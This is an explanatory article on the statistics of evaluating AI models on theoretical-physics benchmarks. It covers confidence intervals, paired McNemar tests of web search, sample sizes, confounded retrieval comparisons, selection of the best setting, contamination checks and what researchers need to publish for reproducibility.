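A benchmark is a sample of possible problems, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model solves a share p of n independent problems, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval with web search, so the standard error of its score is √(0.92 × 0.08/50) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

The usual rule of adding and subtracting two standard errors works poorly for scores this close to 100%. The Wilson interval is more suitable, and gives a 95% range of 81% to 97% for Opus and 90% to nearly 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 49 problems.

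Repeating the same problems reduces this error less than adding new ones. Claude Fable 5.2's 35.7% on the original CritPt comes from five attempts at each of 70 problems. If those 350 results were independent, the standard error would be 2.6 points. If the model either always or never solved a given problem, the repeats would add no information and the standard error would be 5.7 points. The actual standard error lies between these values.

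Linked questions also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. The 390 test questions in PhoPile come from only 202 main problems. The prompt for each part included the model's earlier answers, so one early mistake could lead to several wrong answers.

### Did search help GPT-6 Astra?

When one model attempts the same problems under two conditions, most results are the same both times. Only the problems whose results change can show which condition is better. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with search and 46 without. Its results differed on three problems, all of which it solved only with search.

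If search made no difference, each of the three problems whose results changed would be equally likely to favour either condition. The chance of all three favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, which is the p-value from the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results. The data therefore don't show that search helped or that it was useless. For the p-value to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05, at least six results would have had to change. Six changes, all in the same direction, would give 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03.

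For GLM-5.3, which lost 11 problems with search and gained six, the same test gives p = 0.33. Four of those losses came from GLM's sign error, so counting them separately overstates the evidence against search. If they are counted as one loss, the split is eight to six and p rises to 0.79.

A five-point effect means that, in every 100 problems, search adds five more successes than it removes. The number of problems needed to detect it depends on how many results change in either direction. The table assumes one attempt per condition, independent problems, and an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05.

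| Share of results that change | Agent with a similar share | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, all of them gains | GPT-6 Astra (6%) | About 160 |
| 20% | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (20%) | About 630 |
| 34% | GLM-5.3 (34%) | About 1,070 |

Running each problem several times would lower the last two figures, because some of those changes are due to chance. It would hardly lower the first, which is high because search helps with only one problem in 20. Repeated runs on the existing 50 problems could show that search helps with two or three of them, but that would be weak evidence about theoretical physics in general.

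### Measuring a gain from retrieval or prompting

To measure what a retriever or a prompt adds, an experimenter has to change only that and keep the model, questions and grader the same. Otherwise the difference in scores also includes the effects of whatever else changed.

Hugging Face took the baseline scores for its physics-intern system from Artificial Analysis instead of running all the models alone under its own conditions. The three scores with the system correspond to 11, 15 and 22 of CritPt's 70 problems. This suggests one run per problem, whereas the baselines are averages of five runs. All three models improved by seven to 14 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But Hugging Face also presented the system as the new leader on CritPt, when its best score, 31.4%, was above GPT-5.5 Pro's 30.6% by only slightly more than half a problem.

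A change of grader can go unnoticed because the benchmark keeps its name. For UGPhysics, Ansari and colleagues used only 100 of the English questions and replaced the original grader, GPT-4o, with a newer model, even for the scores they call uncorrected. GPT-5.6 Sol's uncorrected 83.0% is therefore not directly comparable with o1-mini's 49.8%. The gap is too wide for these changes to explain all of it, but 33 points is only a rough measure of the progress between the two models.

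### Picking the best of several settings

Even a well-controlled comparison can exaggerate a gain if the experimenter tries many settings and reports only the best. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on PhoPile in 12 settings, combining four retrievers with one, two or three retrieved examples. The scores ranged from 22.4% to 29.0%, compared with 26.4% without retrieval. The best setting alone shows a gain of 2.6 points, but the average over all 12 is 25.0%, a loss of 1.4 points.

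Luck alone can produce a gain as large as the observed 2.6 points. Suppose retrieval had no effect, so that GPT-4's true accuracy was 26.4% in every setting. With 390 independent questions, each score would have a standard error of 2.2 points. The highest of 12 independent scores would be too high by about 1.6 standard errors on average, or 3.6 points. The actual inflation is smaller because all the settings share the same questions, so a hard set lowers every score together. Still, the observed gain is no reason to expect the same retriever to score highest on new questions.

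The remedy is to choose the retriever or prompt on one set of questions and measure its gain on another. With PhoPile, an experimenter could pick a retriever using the 2019 olympiads and then test it once on the 2020 and 2021 olympiads. Zheng and colleagues publish the results for every setting, so readers can at least calculate the average themselves.

### Tests for contamination

*UGPhysics* checked whether models had memorized its problems. It joined each problem to its solution, picked random positions in the text, and had the model predict the next five tokens at each. It counted an item as contaminated if the predictions matched the original text.

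Of the eight open-weight models tested, Qwen2.5-Math-72B had the highest contamination rate, with 0.75% of items flagged as contaminated. Items that were both flagged and correctly answered made up 0.68% of the set, so the model solved about 90% of the flagged items, compared with 39.5% of the whole set. Memorization could explain the difference, but short, formulaic solutions are also easier both to predict and to work out. In either case, the flagged items added less than one percentage point to the model's score, so verbatim memorization of this kind hardly affected the results.

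The test would miss a problem that a model had learned in different wording. Standard exercises recur in many textbooks with small changes, and the team translated the English versions from Chinese, so no earlier book contains that exact text. The published results also leave out GPT-4o and the highest-scoring model, o1-mini.

Further training can also hide memorized text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a contamination rate of 0.0%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which has the same base model, had 0.65%. The distilled model may have seen the same problems but become worse at continuing a textbook passage word for word. A result from early 2025 also doesn't rule out contamination in later models, whose developers could have collected UGPhysics itself from the web.

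### Different rankings on public and original problems

A model trained on more textbooks may outscore another on public problems but score lower on unpublished ones. The audit's corrected scores show such a reversal.

| Benchmark | Questions | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Existing exercises or similar | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | Existing exercises or similar | 84.8% | 87.8% |
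| UGPhysics | Existing exercises or similar | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | Original, by experts | 75.7% | 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | Original, by experts | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| CritPt | Original, by experts | 78.2% | 54.6% |

Gemini leads on all three sets of familiar problems and Fable on all three sets of original ones. This could be because Gemini relies more on memory, or because Fable had tools on the original sets only, while Gemini never had any. Gemini's leads are also only two to three points on sets of 74 to 87 questions, which is less than one standard error of either score. A fair test of memory would give both models the same tools throughout and use public and unpublished problems of similar difficulty.

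### What another group needs to reproduce a score

Even two runs by the same team can produce different scores that the published settings don't explain. To select PRISM-Physics questions for review, Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol one attempt at each of 100 questions, and the benchmark's own grader accepted 26 answers. In their main evaluation, with the same model, effort level and questions, the score before correction averaged 13% over four attempts, and the model solved only 24 questions at least once. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so some other setting probably differed, such as the prompt or the required answer format.

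To let another group reproduce a score, researchers need to publish:

- the benchmark version and the list of questions used, with the reason for leaving out any others;
- the exact model version, reasoning effort, temperature and output limit, and the dates of the runs;
- the complete prompt, including system instructions and solved examples;
- for retrieval, the store, the retriever, the number of texts and the texts themselves;
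- the agent software, its tools and packages, any internet access, and the limits on time and turns;
- the number of attempts, how the score combines them, and how it treats blocked, unfinished or unreadable answers;
- the grader's code, or its model and prompt, with tolerances, the rule for multi-part answers and its error rate on a sample that people have checked;
- every setting tried, including those that did worse;
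- the response and verdict for each attempt at each question.

Seemingly minor details, such as how failed requests are handled and what hardware is used, can change scores. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and then reviews the question by hand. A team that marked every failed request as a wrong answer would report lower accuracy. Chandra and colleagues gave each agent a machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. A faster machine might allow a slow numerical solution to finish within the eight-hour limit when it otherwise wouldn't.

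Per-question results are the most useful item on the list and often the hardest to get. The paired test for GPT-6 Astra was possible only because Chandra and colleagues reported which problems it solved in each condition. CritPt's server returns only a total, so Ansari and colleagues could not find out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers it had rejected. There is good reason to keep CritPt's answers private, but the server could still return a verdict on each numbered question. Other groups could then run paired tests without seeing the answers, though they would still need the answers to re-mark responses.
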